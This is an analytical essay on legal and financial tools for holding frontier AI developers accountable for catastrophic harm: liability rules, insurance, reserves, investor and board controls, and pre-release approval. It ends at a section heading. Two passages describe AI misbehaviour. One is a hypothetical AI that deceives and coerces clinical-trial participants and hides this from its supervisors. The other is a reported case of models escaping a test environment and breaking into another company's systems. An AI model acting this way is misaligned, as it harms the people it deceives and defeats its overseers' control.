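The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is model legislation that would extend strict liability to the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. This liability would apply when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer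 that helped build the model. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. If a nearly bankrupt start-up adapted a rich company's public model and caused a disaster, the victims could claim against the rich company.

The European Union dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Its new product liability rules cover software and are due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the product was defective.

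Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a negligence rule requires them only to follow established ones. Courts would also no longer have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

However, strict liability can weaken a company's incentive to take care if it cannot pay damages in full. Under that rule, the earlier developer with $4 billion in assets skipped $100 million of testing because cutting the chance of a ruinous accident from 5% to 4% saved it only $40 million. Under a negligence rule, if a court would regard the testing as reasonable care, the developer could spend $100 million and owe nothing after an accident, or skip the testing and face a 5% chance of losing $4 billion, an average loss of $200 million. It would choose to test. The owners of an insolvent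 developer would skip the testing under either rule because they have no stake left.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to charge a company for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while the company can still pay. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more.

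Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

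This makes the company pay for the whole risk only if every such deployment leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in four did, the company would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct this, the court would have to award $8 billion, which fewer companies could afford.

Current American law makes punitive damages of this kind hard to win. They generally require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and an award of $2 billion would be 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer paper, adds that no court has based punitive damages on harm that might have happened but did not. According to the summary, legislation is a more likely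 route than court rulings. Legislation could also announce the rule in advance, so that companies could respond before the first case.

The award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator did beforehand because it would have seen how the system failed.

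He concedes that the scheme works poorly if catastrophes come without smaller warnings. Companies might also learn to prevent small failures without making a large one less likely. Under his framework, courts would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Any liability rule might discourage a developer from investigating its own models, because victims could use its findings against it.

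Near-miss damages would do little to restrain a company that was already insolvent. If it went into Chapter 7, claims for punitive damages would rank behind those of ordinary unsecured creditors, so the victims would probably never collect them. A large award could even cause the gambling it was meant to prevent. Suppose a developer is worth $6 billion and owes $5 billion, so its owners have $1 billion to protect. A $2 billion award would make the developer insolvent and give its owners a reason to gamble.

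### Minimum assets and bonds

A law could instead require every developer to hold enough money to pay victims. In the worked example, the debt-free developer with a 25% chance of a hit expected $4.45 billion from early release and $4 billion from careful release. If it had to keep $10 billion in reserve, early release would carry a 5% chance of losing that money, an average loss of $500 million. That would reduce the expected value of early release to $3.95 billion, less than the $4 billion from careful release, so the developer would choose to be careful.

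An insolvent developer could not easily raise the reserve. Suppose investors gave the indebted developer $10 billion and it released its model carefully. The company would be worth $14 billion and owe $5 billion. Even if the investors received all the shares, they would hold only $9 billion and lose $1 billion, because their money would first cover the shortfall on the company's debt. They would refuse to invest, and the company could not release anything. The rule would prevent the gamble, but also the careful release, which was worth $4 billion.

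The law could let investors take the reserve back ahead of the lenders if no accident happened. That would make the money easier to raise, but it would also bring back the incentive to gamble. Early release would cost the investors $500 million of the reserve on average and bring the owners $2 billion, so the two groups could agree to release early and share the gain.

Critics also worry that asset rules push more companies into distress. A start-up that sets aside $1 billion has that much less to survive a bad year, and running out of money is one thing that makes companies careless. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring larger reserves only for more dangerous models. They could also accept a bond, so that the developer pays a guarantor a fee instead of tying up the full amount. Similar bonds reduced environmental damage by Texas oil and gas producers, but few guarantors would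 back an insolvent company.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a bill the company pays now. An early release in the worked example has a 5% chance of doing $50 billion of harm, so an insurer that covered all of it would have to charge $2.5 billion to break even. It would charge nothing for a careful release, which carries no such risk in the example. After paying the premium, the debt-free developer expects $1.95 billion from an early release instead of $4.45 billion. A careful release is still worth $4 billion, so the developer waits.

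The indebted developer still rushes if it can borrow the insurance premium, which raises its debts from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. It has a 20% chance of a hit, which would make the company worth $15 billion and leave the owners $7.5 billion after debts. That chance is worth an average of $1.5 billion to the owners, while a careful release would leave them with nothing.

| Average result of early release by the indebted developer | No insurance | Insurance with a borrowed premium |
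|---|---|---|
| Owners | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Lenders, after subtracting any new loan | $1.75 billion | −$0.25 billion |
| Victims | −$2.5 billion | nothing |
| Total | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |

The release is just as wasteful with the insurance, which shifts a $2.5 billion loss from the victims to the lenders and owners. The lenders bear $2 billion of it and the owners only $0.5 billion.

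A lender who understood the plan would refuse to fund it. If the new loan ranked equally with the old ones and carried no interest, the lender could expect to get back only $750 million of its $2.5 billion. To break even, it would have to demand a repayment of $10 billion if the plan succeeded, which is everything the owners hoped to keep. But if a lender agreed in better times to let the developer borrow on demand, the developer may not need to ask for a new loan.

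The insurer therefore has to be able to stop the release by refusing cover. Weil supports a rule that would bar a developer from releasing its model if it could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to insure itself. This gives a more cautious party a say in the release. However, an insurer that receives a fair premium has no financial reason to refuse. To stop an insolvent company, the law or the insurer would have to require the company to finish testing before it could be covered, however much it offered to pay.

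Partial cover might be enough for a solvent company. Insurers could probably provide $20 billion of cover, and the $1 billion premium would still persuade the debt-free developer to wait. Even $9 billion of cover, at a premium of $450 million, would remove its gain from rushing. A reserve would have the same effect only if the developer set aside the full $9 billion, so insurance strains its cash much less.

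### A single insurer for AI catastrophes

American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Compulsory catastrophe insurance for AI developers is still a proposal, and Trout based his version on the nuclear rules. Under his proposal, developers would be strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a cap, and victims could not sue anyone else. Like Weil's proposal, it would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes.

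Weil opposes a cap on liability and wants AI developers to bear the whole risk. He argues that the nuclear system, whatever its merits for reactors, does not suit AI, because regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap well above what it could pay removes little of its incentive to be careful. He expects insurance premiums to be prohibitive without a cap.

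Trout recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only against catastrophes, many of which ordinary policies exclude. He wants a single specialised insurer to provide the cover, ideally a mutual, meaning one owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since it would then be insuring itself.

He prefers a single insurer because competition discourages insurers from improving safety. An insurer that pays for safety research helps its rivals, who can use the results for free, and one that imposes strict conditions may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. A single insurer whose customers are required to buy from it has neither problem. It could charge too much, but regulators could limit its premiums, and if it were a mutual, any excess would belong to the customers, who own it.

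The nuclear industry shows how this can work. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers covers damage to the public and sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. A mutual insurer that competes with it for some kinds of cover requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-policing body. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the government's nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

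### Can insurers do this well?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Trout answers that nuclear insurers handled the same problem by modelling how an accident could happen and by inspecting plants. But AI developers release new models every few months, whereas a reactor changes little from year to year, so AI insurers would have to keep repeating the work.

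The premium does not have to be exact to deter early release. If the insurer in the example underestimated the chance of disaster fivefold, at 1% instead of 5%, it would charge $500 million for full cover. Early release would then be worth $3.95 billion to the debt-free developer, which would still wait. If the insurer underestimated the chance tenfold, at 0.5%, it would charge $250 million and the developer would release early.

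Another objection is that insured companies become careless because someone else pays for their accidents. This depends on whether the insurer can see how careful a company is. Suppose it cannot tell whether the debt-free developer has finished its tests, so it charges $2.5 billion either way. A careful release is then worth $1.5 billion and an early one $1.95 billion, so the developer rushes, as it did without insurance. Insurers can act to prevent this, for example by inspecting the company, making it pay the first part of any loss and charging less for better safeguards. Trout accepts that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

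In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would manage this, citing insurers' poor record in cybersecurity. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers often kept investigations of data breaches confidential and discouraged investigators from writing reports, so that victims could not use the findings in court. This also made it harder for insurers to learn which precautions worked. Trout acknowledges similar failures elsewhere, including insurers that charged too little to win customers and others that rewarded box-ticking.

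His plan avoids some of the conditions behind these failures. A single insurer would not have to cut prices to win customers, and it could study a handful of developers closely. Strict liability would give lawyers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, because victims would not have to prove carelessness. But a developer would still have reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm, or that its next model was dangerous enough to raise its premium. Much would depend on whether the insurer had the right to inspect models before release.

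Compulsory insurance could also correct for developers' optimism about risk. Trout thinks the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious ones hold back. Such a developer might ignore the threat of a lawsuit it never expects to face, but it would still have to pay insurance premiums.

### Making other developers pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe in full, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states have similar arrangements under which insurance companies help pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers. Nuclear operators also share the cost of a large accident at any of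 their plants, up to a limit for each reactor.

Shared liability would give a failing developer's rivals a reason to watch the company and share safety technology with it, though it would not directly change what the company's owners stand to lose. In the worked example without insurance, rivals would expect to pay $2.5 billion if the indebted developer rushed, while its owners would gain only $2 billion. The rivals would save money by paying the owners slightly more than $2 billion to wait. They might instead lend the company money on the condition that it finish its tests.

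Such payments would be risky because a struggling developer could earn money by threatening to be reckless. Competition law might also forbid rivals from agreeing to delay a product. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, but suggests that the law explicitly exempt them.

Friedman would normally make rivals pay for a company's mistakes only after that company had used up everything it had. Its owners would lose as much as they do now, so they would have no less reason to take care. The public already bears the losses that a bankrupt company cannot pay, and this rule would move them to the rest of the industry, which can do something about the danger. He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse might be dangerous, for example because a less scrupulous buyer could acquire its technology. Those exceptions would weaken the deterrent, since the owners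 might keep their stake, so Friedman suggests treating the money as a loan that the rescued company must repay.

Sharing liability among developers also has limits. A comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* estimates that joint liability would increase the largest harm developers could pay for by less than a factor of ten. A disaster big enough to alarm investors could also lower every developer's value just when they all had to pay.

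### Making shareholders pay beyond their stake

The most direct way to put the cost back on owners is to remove limited liability. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay for harm to outsiders when their company could not. Each would owe in proportion to their shares, so the owner of 1% of the company would owe 1% of the unpaid damages. Shareholders would still not owe the company's ordinary debts, because lenders and suppliers can protect themselves in their contracts.

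This rule could do the most of any here to change the incentives of an insolvent company's owners, because they would have to pay from their other wealth. In the worked example, the indebted developer's owners gain $2 billion on average by rushing. If they also had to pay for the $50 billion disaster, they would lose $2.5 billion on average by rushing, so they would choose to wait.

But this assumes that all the owners could pay. Suppose a founder owns 20% of the shares and has $1 billion of other wealth. A hit would bring the founder $2 billion, an average gain of $400 million. After a disaster, the founder would owe $10 billion but could lose only $1 billion, an average loss of $50 million, so the founder would still want to rush. An investor who owned the other 80% and could pay in full would expect a net loss of $400 million and would want to wait. The rule would work only if investors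 like this could overrule the founder.

Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, objected in 1992 that shares would move to people whom courts could not easily reach, such as foreign investors or funds with few other assets. Hansmann and Kraakman had anticipated that shareholders might try to sell before anyone sued, and proposed placing liability on whoever held the shares when managers first realised that claims were likely. Shareholders who sold after that point would still be liable, but an investor who had sold years earlier because the company's work looked dangerous would not.

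Limited liability is now the normal rule in every American state, but California made shareholders pay a proportionate part of their company's debts until 1931. Many states also once imposed double liability on bank shareholders, who could lose their investment and then owe up to the face value of their shares. Richard Grossman compared states with different rules in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) and found that banks with double liability took less risk in calm periods, but not during widespread financial distress. This is discouraging for a rule meant to restrain failing companies, although banks' losses fell mainly on depositors, who, unlike accident victims, could withdraw their money if they were worried.

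### Combining liability with compulsory testing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models how liability and testing could work together. A developer chooses how novel to make its AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its harm is harder to predict. The developer can release it to everyone immediately or test it on a small group first. Under limited liability, the damages the developer pays cannot exceed its revenue.

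When damages are capped in this way, the developer releases too early. But if a regulator also requires a trial that reveals exactly how harmful the system is, the outcome is close to the best possible.

Limited liability encourages a developer to release a dangerous system only while there is a chance that no harm will happen. Suppose a system would earn $4 billion and has a 10% chance of doing $50 billion of harm. The average harm is $5 billion, which is more than the revenue, so the system should not be released. But the developer can lose only its revenue, and it has a 90% chance of keeping it. Release is therefore worth $3.6 billion to the developer, so it goes ahead. If testing showed that the system was certain to do the harm, damages would take all the revenue and the developer would have no reason to release it.

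The drawback of this policy is that even a system safe enough for immediate release has to go through a trial. The paper argues that this drawback is minor because the trial takes up only a small part of the time people use the system.

A revised version by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assumes that trials leave some uncertainty and finds, unlike the earlier version, that the regulator must be able to refuse a release after seeing the results. Suppose a trial raises the estimated chance of the $50 billion disaster from 10% to 40%. The developer still has a 60% chance of keeping $4 billion, worth $2.4 billion on average, so it releases a system with an expected harm of $20 billion. The revised paper also allows for developers that are more optimistic than the regulator, and finds that even unlimited damages may not deter them, since they don't expect to pay.

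The revised version's assumptions fit AI better, because no test can show exactly how much harm a powerful model will do. But that version takes the system's design as given. In the earlier version, developers chose the design and still built systems that were too risky, even though a regulator could refuse a release. Together, the two versions suggest that liability may still matter before the trial, when a developer decides what to build.

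Neither version includes a company with old debts. Such a company could gamble even if it knew exactly how much harm it would do. Suppose a trial showed that the indebted developer's early release would certainly do $3 billion of harm but still had a 20% chance of being a hit. If it were a hit, the company would be worth $15 billion, and the owners would keep $7 billion after it paid its debts and the damages. A 20% chance of $7 billion is worth $1.4 billion on average, so the owners would release the model unless someone had the power to stop them.

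## What investors and boards can do

Investors and directors can stop a release before it happens, while courts can make a company pay only after it has done harm. Investors can withhold money or attach conditions to it, and directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. But some of them would profit from a gamble on safety, so they may have little reason to use these powers.

### Do investors want to stop the gamble?

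Lenders usually want a company to be cautious, because a failed gamble can cost them most of their loan, but a venture fund may want the opposite. Suppose a start-up could sell itself for $200 million or rush out a model that has a 10% chance of making it worth $3 billion and a 90% chance of ruining it. The rushed release is worth $300 million on average. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company might still prefer the sale. But a fund with shares in 30 such companies has about a 96% chance of at least one success if they all gamble and their outcomes are independent, so it can reasonably prefer the gamble every time, unless a liquidation preference gives it most of the sale price. Spreading its money protects a fund less if it invests mainly in AI, because a disaster at one developer could scare investors away from the others.

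An investor with stakes in two rivals loses less when one falls behind, because the other gains. In the earlier race, the laggard's owners gained $88 billion on average by rushing. Suppose the leader is also worth $400 billion if it wins and $40 billion if it loses, and that it wins if the laggard causes a disaster. The laggard's rush then costs the leader's owners $90 billion on average.

| Investor's holdings | Investor's average gain if the laggard rushes |
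|---|---|
| 10% of the laggard | $8.8 billion |
| 10% of the laggard and 5% of the leader | $4.3 billion |
| 10% of each | −$0.2 billion |
| 10% of each, if a disaster would also halve the leader's value | −$1.2 billion |

In this example, an investor wants the laggard to be careful only if it owns nearly as large a share of the leader.

Few of the big technology companies' holdings are that balanced. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which would have bought less than 2% of it. Microsoft would probably still gain if OpenAI were trailing Anthropic and rushed to catch up. Google and Amazon both have billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Amazon also agreed in early 2026 to invest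 up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Google has a smaller stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI, but would care most about its Gemini business, which it owns outright. All three companies also sell computing power to developers, so they earn more when everyone trains larger models.

Google and Amazon cannot simply vote for caution at Anthropic, because their class of shares has no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Their influence comes from their contracts and from deciding whether to invest more.

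Economists disagree about whether companies compete less when they share owners. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same funds owned shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the pattern came from the airlines' market shares, not from their shared ownership.

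Research on drug start-ups is closer to the case of AI. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor (2023) found that venture funds with stakes in competing start-ups held back projects and withheld money at the start-up that was behind. An AI developer in that position would have less money to race, but it would also be closer to running out of cash, and its founders, who own no shares in the rival, would have more reason to gamble. None of these studies measured safety, so nobody knows whether shared ownership would make AI developers more careful.

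### Loans with safety conditions

A loan agreement could bar a developer from releasing a model until an outside tester had completed agreed tests. This partly answers Jensen and Meckling's objection that lenders would have to act as managers, since the lender would only have to check that the tests were complete. If the developer broke the condition, the lender could demand its money back. That threat would hardly deter owners who expect to lose everything anyway, so the lender would need to learn of the planned release in time to ask a court to block it.

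Such a condition protects the lender, who can also waive it. In the worked example, the lenders would enforce it because early release costs them $2.25 billion on average. But with the higher 25% chance of a hit considered earlier, early release is worth more to the owners and lenders together than careful release. The owners could then offer the lenders a larger share of any success in return for permission to release early, and both would gain. The victims would still bear the risk of a disaster without having been asked.

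Many lenders adjust a loan's interest rate according to whether the borrower meets environmental targets, but usually by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $5 billion loan, a change of 0.05 percentage points is worth $2.5 million a year, which is too little to make an AI company delay a flagship model by even a day.

### Money released in stages

Investors often provide money in stages as a company meets targets, usually for products or revenue. Google, for example, can make $30 billion in funding for Anthropic conditional on such targets. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites Gad Weiss's argument that venture investors can use staged funding to make safety a lower priority for a company. The paper also describes how much investors can demand. SoftBank, for instance, made new funding for OpenAI conditional on replacing a structure that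 capped investors' profits.

Investors could use the same leverage to demand testing. The start-up in the earlier example has five months of cash and six months of testing to do. If it spends $20 million a month, an investor could promise another $40 million after the fifth month of tests, giving it two more months to finish them and find its next round of funding. The promise should depend on the company completing the tests, not on the model passing them, because otherwise the company would have a reason to choose easy ones. The investor would therefore sometimes pay for a model that turned out to be too dangerous to sell.

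### A guaranteed share in a sale

In the earlier example, investors with a $100 million preference received all of a $90 million sale, and the founders received nothing. Suppose the founders could instead take a gamble with a 10% chance of making the company worth $400 million and a 90% chance of making it worthless. The gamble's expected value is $24 million for the founders, who own 60% of the company, and $16 million for the investors. If the investors gave the founders $25 million of the sale price, they would keep $65 million, and both groups would prefer the sale.

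Investors make such concessions, but seldom on this scale. Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried (2010) found that venture investors sometimes gave up part of their preference when they sold Silicon Valley companies, though the amounts tended to be small. When a competitor bought the translation software company Trados for $60 million in 2005, Trados's managers received $7.8 million, or 13% of the price, under a plan that rewarded them for completing a sale. The same share of a $90 million sale would be $11.7 million, about half of what the founders in the example would need.

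Guaranteeing founders a share of the proceeds from a sale could also encourage the gamble it is meant to prevent. If the company would still find a buyer after a disappointing release, the founders could release a model without the agreed tests and still collect their share. The guarantee should therefore lapse if they skip those tests.

### Money reserved for safety

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) reports that the team struggled to get enough computing power before OpenAI dissolved it. OpenAI was growing fast at the time, and a company that could not pay its bills would find such a promise even harder to keep.

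A developer could make the promise more secure by paying an outside tester in advance, or by putting cash in a separate trust that can spend it only on safety. Cash in the company's own account would be available to its creditors in a bankruptcy. The company's shares would be a poor substitute for cash, because they lose value just as the company runs out of money. A fund like Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the company in shares, would have this weakness if it were relied on to pay for safety in a crisis.

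A reserve for testing would also have to cover wages and computing bills while the tests run. In an earlier example, owners refused even free testing because the delay raised the chance of running out of money by two percentage points.

### Directors' duties near insolvency

Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Even when a company is insolvent and its shareholders would gain from a reckless gamble, the law makes directors consider others' interests only to a limited extent.

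OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. In Gheewalla (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that creditors cannot directly sue directors for breaching their duties to the company, even if it is insolvent. Creditors of an insolvent company can sue on its behalf, but any damages go to the company. Directors of a company that is nearly insolvent must still run it for the benefit of its shareholders.

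Delaware courts also give directors wide freedom to take risks. In 2014 a court dismissed a creditor's challenge to the directors of Athilon, a financial company that the creditor said was insolvent. The creditor claimed they had switched to riskier investments to benefit the company's owner, who would keep most of the gains while other investors bore the losses. The court treated this strategy, which is very close to gambling for resurrection, as a business decision for the directors to make.

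British law gives creditors somewhat more protection. In Sequana (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered a €135 million dividend that AWA, a paper company, had paid its parent in 2009. AWA was solvent at the time, but it might have had to pay an unknown amount to clean up a polluted American river. It became insolvent almost ten years later. The court ruled that directors must consider creditors' interests once they know, or ought to know, that their company is insolvent or about to be, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. They must give those interests more weight as the company's position worsens. A real but distant risk of insolvency does not trigger this duty, so AWA's directors did not owe it when they paid the dividend.

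Like AWA, a developer about to release an untested model faces a possible liability of unknown size, but its directors need not put creditors' interests ahead of shareholders' unless failure is already probable.

A duty to creditors, even when it applies, does not protect the public. People the company has already harmed may be creditors, but people its next model might harm are not. In the worked example, the duty would favour a careful release, because lenders lose from an early one. But it would also give the insolvent developer a reason to loosen its usage limits, because the extra $300 million it could earn by doing so would all go to creditors.

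Another Delaware rule, which requires directors to monitor their company's most serious risks, may help the public more. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. This duty probably applies to AI developers' boards too. But a board that receives proper safety reports and then chooses a risky release is much harder to sue than one that never asked for reports.

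Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law does not specify how to strike that balance, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do so. OpenAI's corporate charter is stricter on safety and security issues, where directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' money, according to a clause quoted by Fried and Reiter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware apparently insisted on this when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. The clause is an unusually clear rule against gambling with safety to save the owners' investment, but directors could still persuade themselves that the mission requires the company to survive.

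### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It feared that a race in the late stages of development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI might typically do this once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

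The promise addresses the danger that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which a hostile rival close behind makes the leader cut its own safeguards. If the leader knew that this rival would help rather than try to overtake, it could take more time. Losing might also bother OpenAI's staff less if they could work on the winning project.

A laggard's investors would object strongly if it dropped out. In the earlier race, a laggard that rushed was worth $200 billion on average. If it dropped out and kept a smaller business worth $40 billion, its investors would lose $160 billion. The leader's investors would gain $162 billion, so in principle they could pay the laggard to stop, although competition law might forbid it. The Charter does not mention compensation, and a laggard that stopped would still owe its suppliers for computing power.

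The promise still has some legal standing. The attorneys general required OpenAI to adopt the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, including the promise. But Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left the promise out. The attorneys general might be able to enforce the promise, but a rival probably could not use it to demand OpenAI's help.

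OpenAI has never publicly acted on this promise. The closest case was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board reportedly asked Anthropic's chief executive about merging the two companies, but the board was looking for a new leader and did not say that Anthropic was close to success. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-minded and ahead. In 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year, and a company that believes it is about to win has no reason to think the promise applies.

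### Anthropic's trust and founders

If Anthropic were failing, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have no financial stake in a gamble on safety. Because they can choose most of the board, they could appoint directors who preferred an orderly bankruptcy to a reckless release.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's trustees cannot set the company's strategy, so they would have to work through the directors. A merger normally also needs a shareholder vote, and the founders could block a merger with their 50.1% of the vote. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many employees own shares, so they too might gain from a gamble on safety.

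The seven founders share control of their votes. If a majority of them cannot agree, their votes follow the split among ordinary public shareholders, Lichtenberg reports. If the founders disagreed over how to rescue the company, investors who want a profit could therefore end up deciding. The founders' voting power ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

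Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would reduce both what they gain from a successful gamble and what they lose from a disaster, so money should matter less to them, but they would not necessarily be more careful. Their recent decision to delay a training run is weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis, because the company had plenty of cash at the time.

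Neither the trust nor the founders can make investors provide money. An investor asked to rescue Anthropic could not gain control just by buying shares, because selling more shares does not dilute the founders' votes. The investor might instead demand changes to the whole governance structure, as SoftBank did at OpenAI.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all the directors of the OpenAI company. It must approve any merger or sale of the company's main assets, so it could refuse a careless buyer. Its safety committee can delay or halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

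Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the Foundation receives more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. The money is for charity, so the directors cannot keep it. But if OpenAI were insolvent, the Foundation's shares would be worthless, and a successful gamble would restore their value, as it would for any other owner.

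Not For Private Gain also found that every Foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board, and it found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The company must supply the Foundation with staff and resources, which could become scarce if money ran short. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the safety committee about earlier failures of the same kind.

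The law professor Jesse Fried thinks OpenAI might try to weaken these controls if they made it hard to raise money. He told Fortune that if the company could not list its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

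OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company in November 2023. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Concern about safety was reportedly part of the reason. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision moments before it was announced.

Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. When an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with their mission. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to follow him there. The employees also had money at stake, because Thrive had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. After five days the board gave in and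 Altman returned. All but one of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors endangered investors and damaged their own cause, since several of the most safety-minded people later left. They compare the crisis with one at Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors tried to end ice cream sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever, the parent company, responded by giving the local seller permanent rights to continue. Fried and Reiter conclude that directors whom investors cannot remove may do too much as well as too little.

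Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's directors weakened their position by explaining little to staff and investors. They also used their most disruptive power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. Kolter's committee later delayed two models without a revolt, which suggests that a board can more easily postpone a release than dismiss a popular chief executive.

OpenAI was not short of money in 2023, so its board crisis that year does not show how a board would fare at a failing company. Employees at a failing company would have less to lose by leaving, because their shares would be worth little. A rich rival could hire them, as Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and they might then build a model similar to the dangerous one their old board had refused to release.

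## What regulators and bankruptcy courts can do

A regulator can refuse permission even to a developer that could never pay damages. In the worked example, the indebted developer's owners ignore a $50 billion disaster because they will have nothing left to pay with. A refusal still affects them because it removes the 20% chance of a hit that made the gamble attractive.

### Permission before release

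In most countries, a company must show a regulator its trial results before it can sell a new medicine. A similar rule for AI would need a penalty for developers that release without permission. A fine can deter even an insolvent company because it is due even if the gamble succeeds, whereas damages are due when the gamble fails and the company has no money. In the worked example, the owners keep $10 billion if the gamble succeeds, so a $10 billion fine would leave them with no gain from it. A $1 million fine would hardly reduce the $2 billion they expect to gain by rushing.

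Approval takes time, which a struggling developer may not have. Suppose a start-up has eight months of cash and six months of testing left. It could finish its tests and still have two months to sell the model. If the regulator then took three months to decide, the start-up would run out of money a month before the decision, even though it had completed its tests properly. The regulator could avoid this by reviewing results as they come in and working to a deadline.

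A rule about releases also doesn't cover harm that happens before a release. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had escaped from a test environment. And a regulator has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, because no later order can recall them.

### Powers in late 2026

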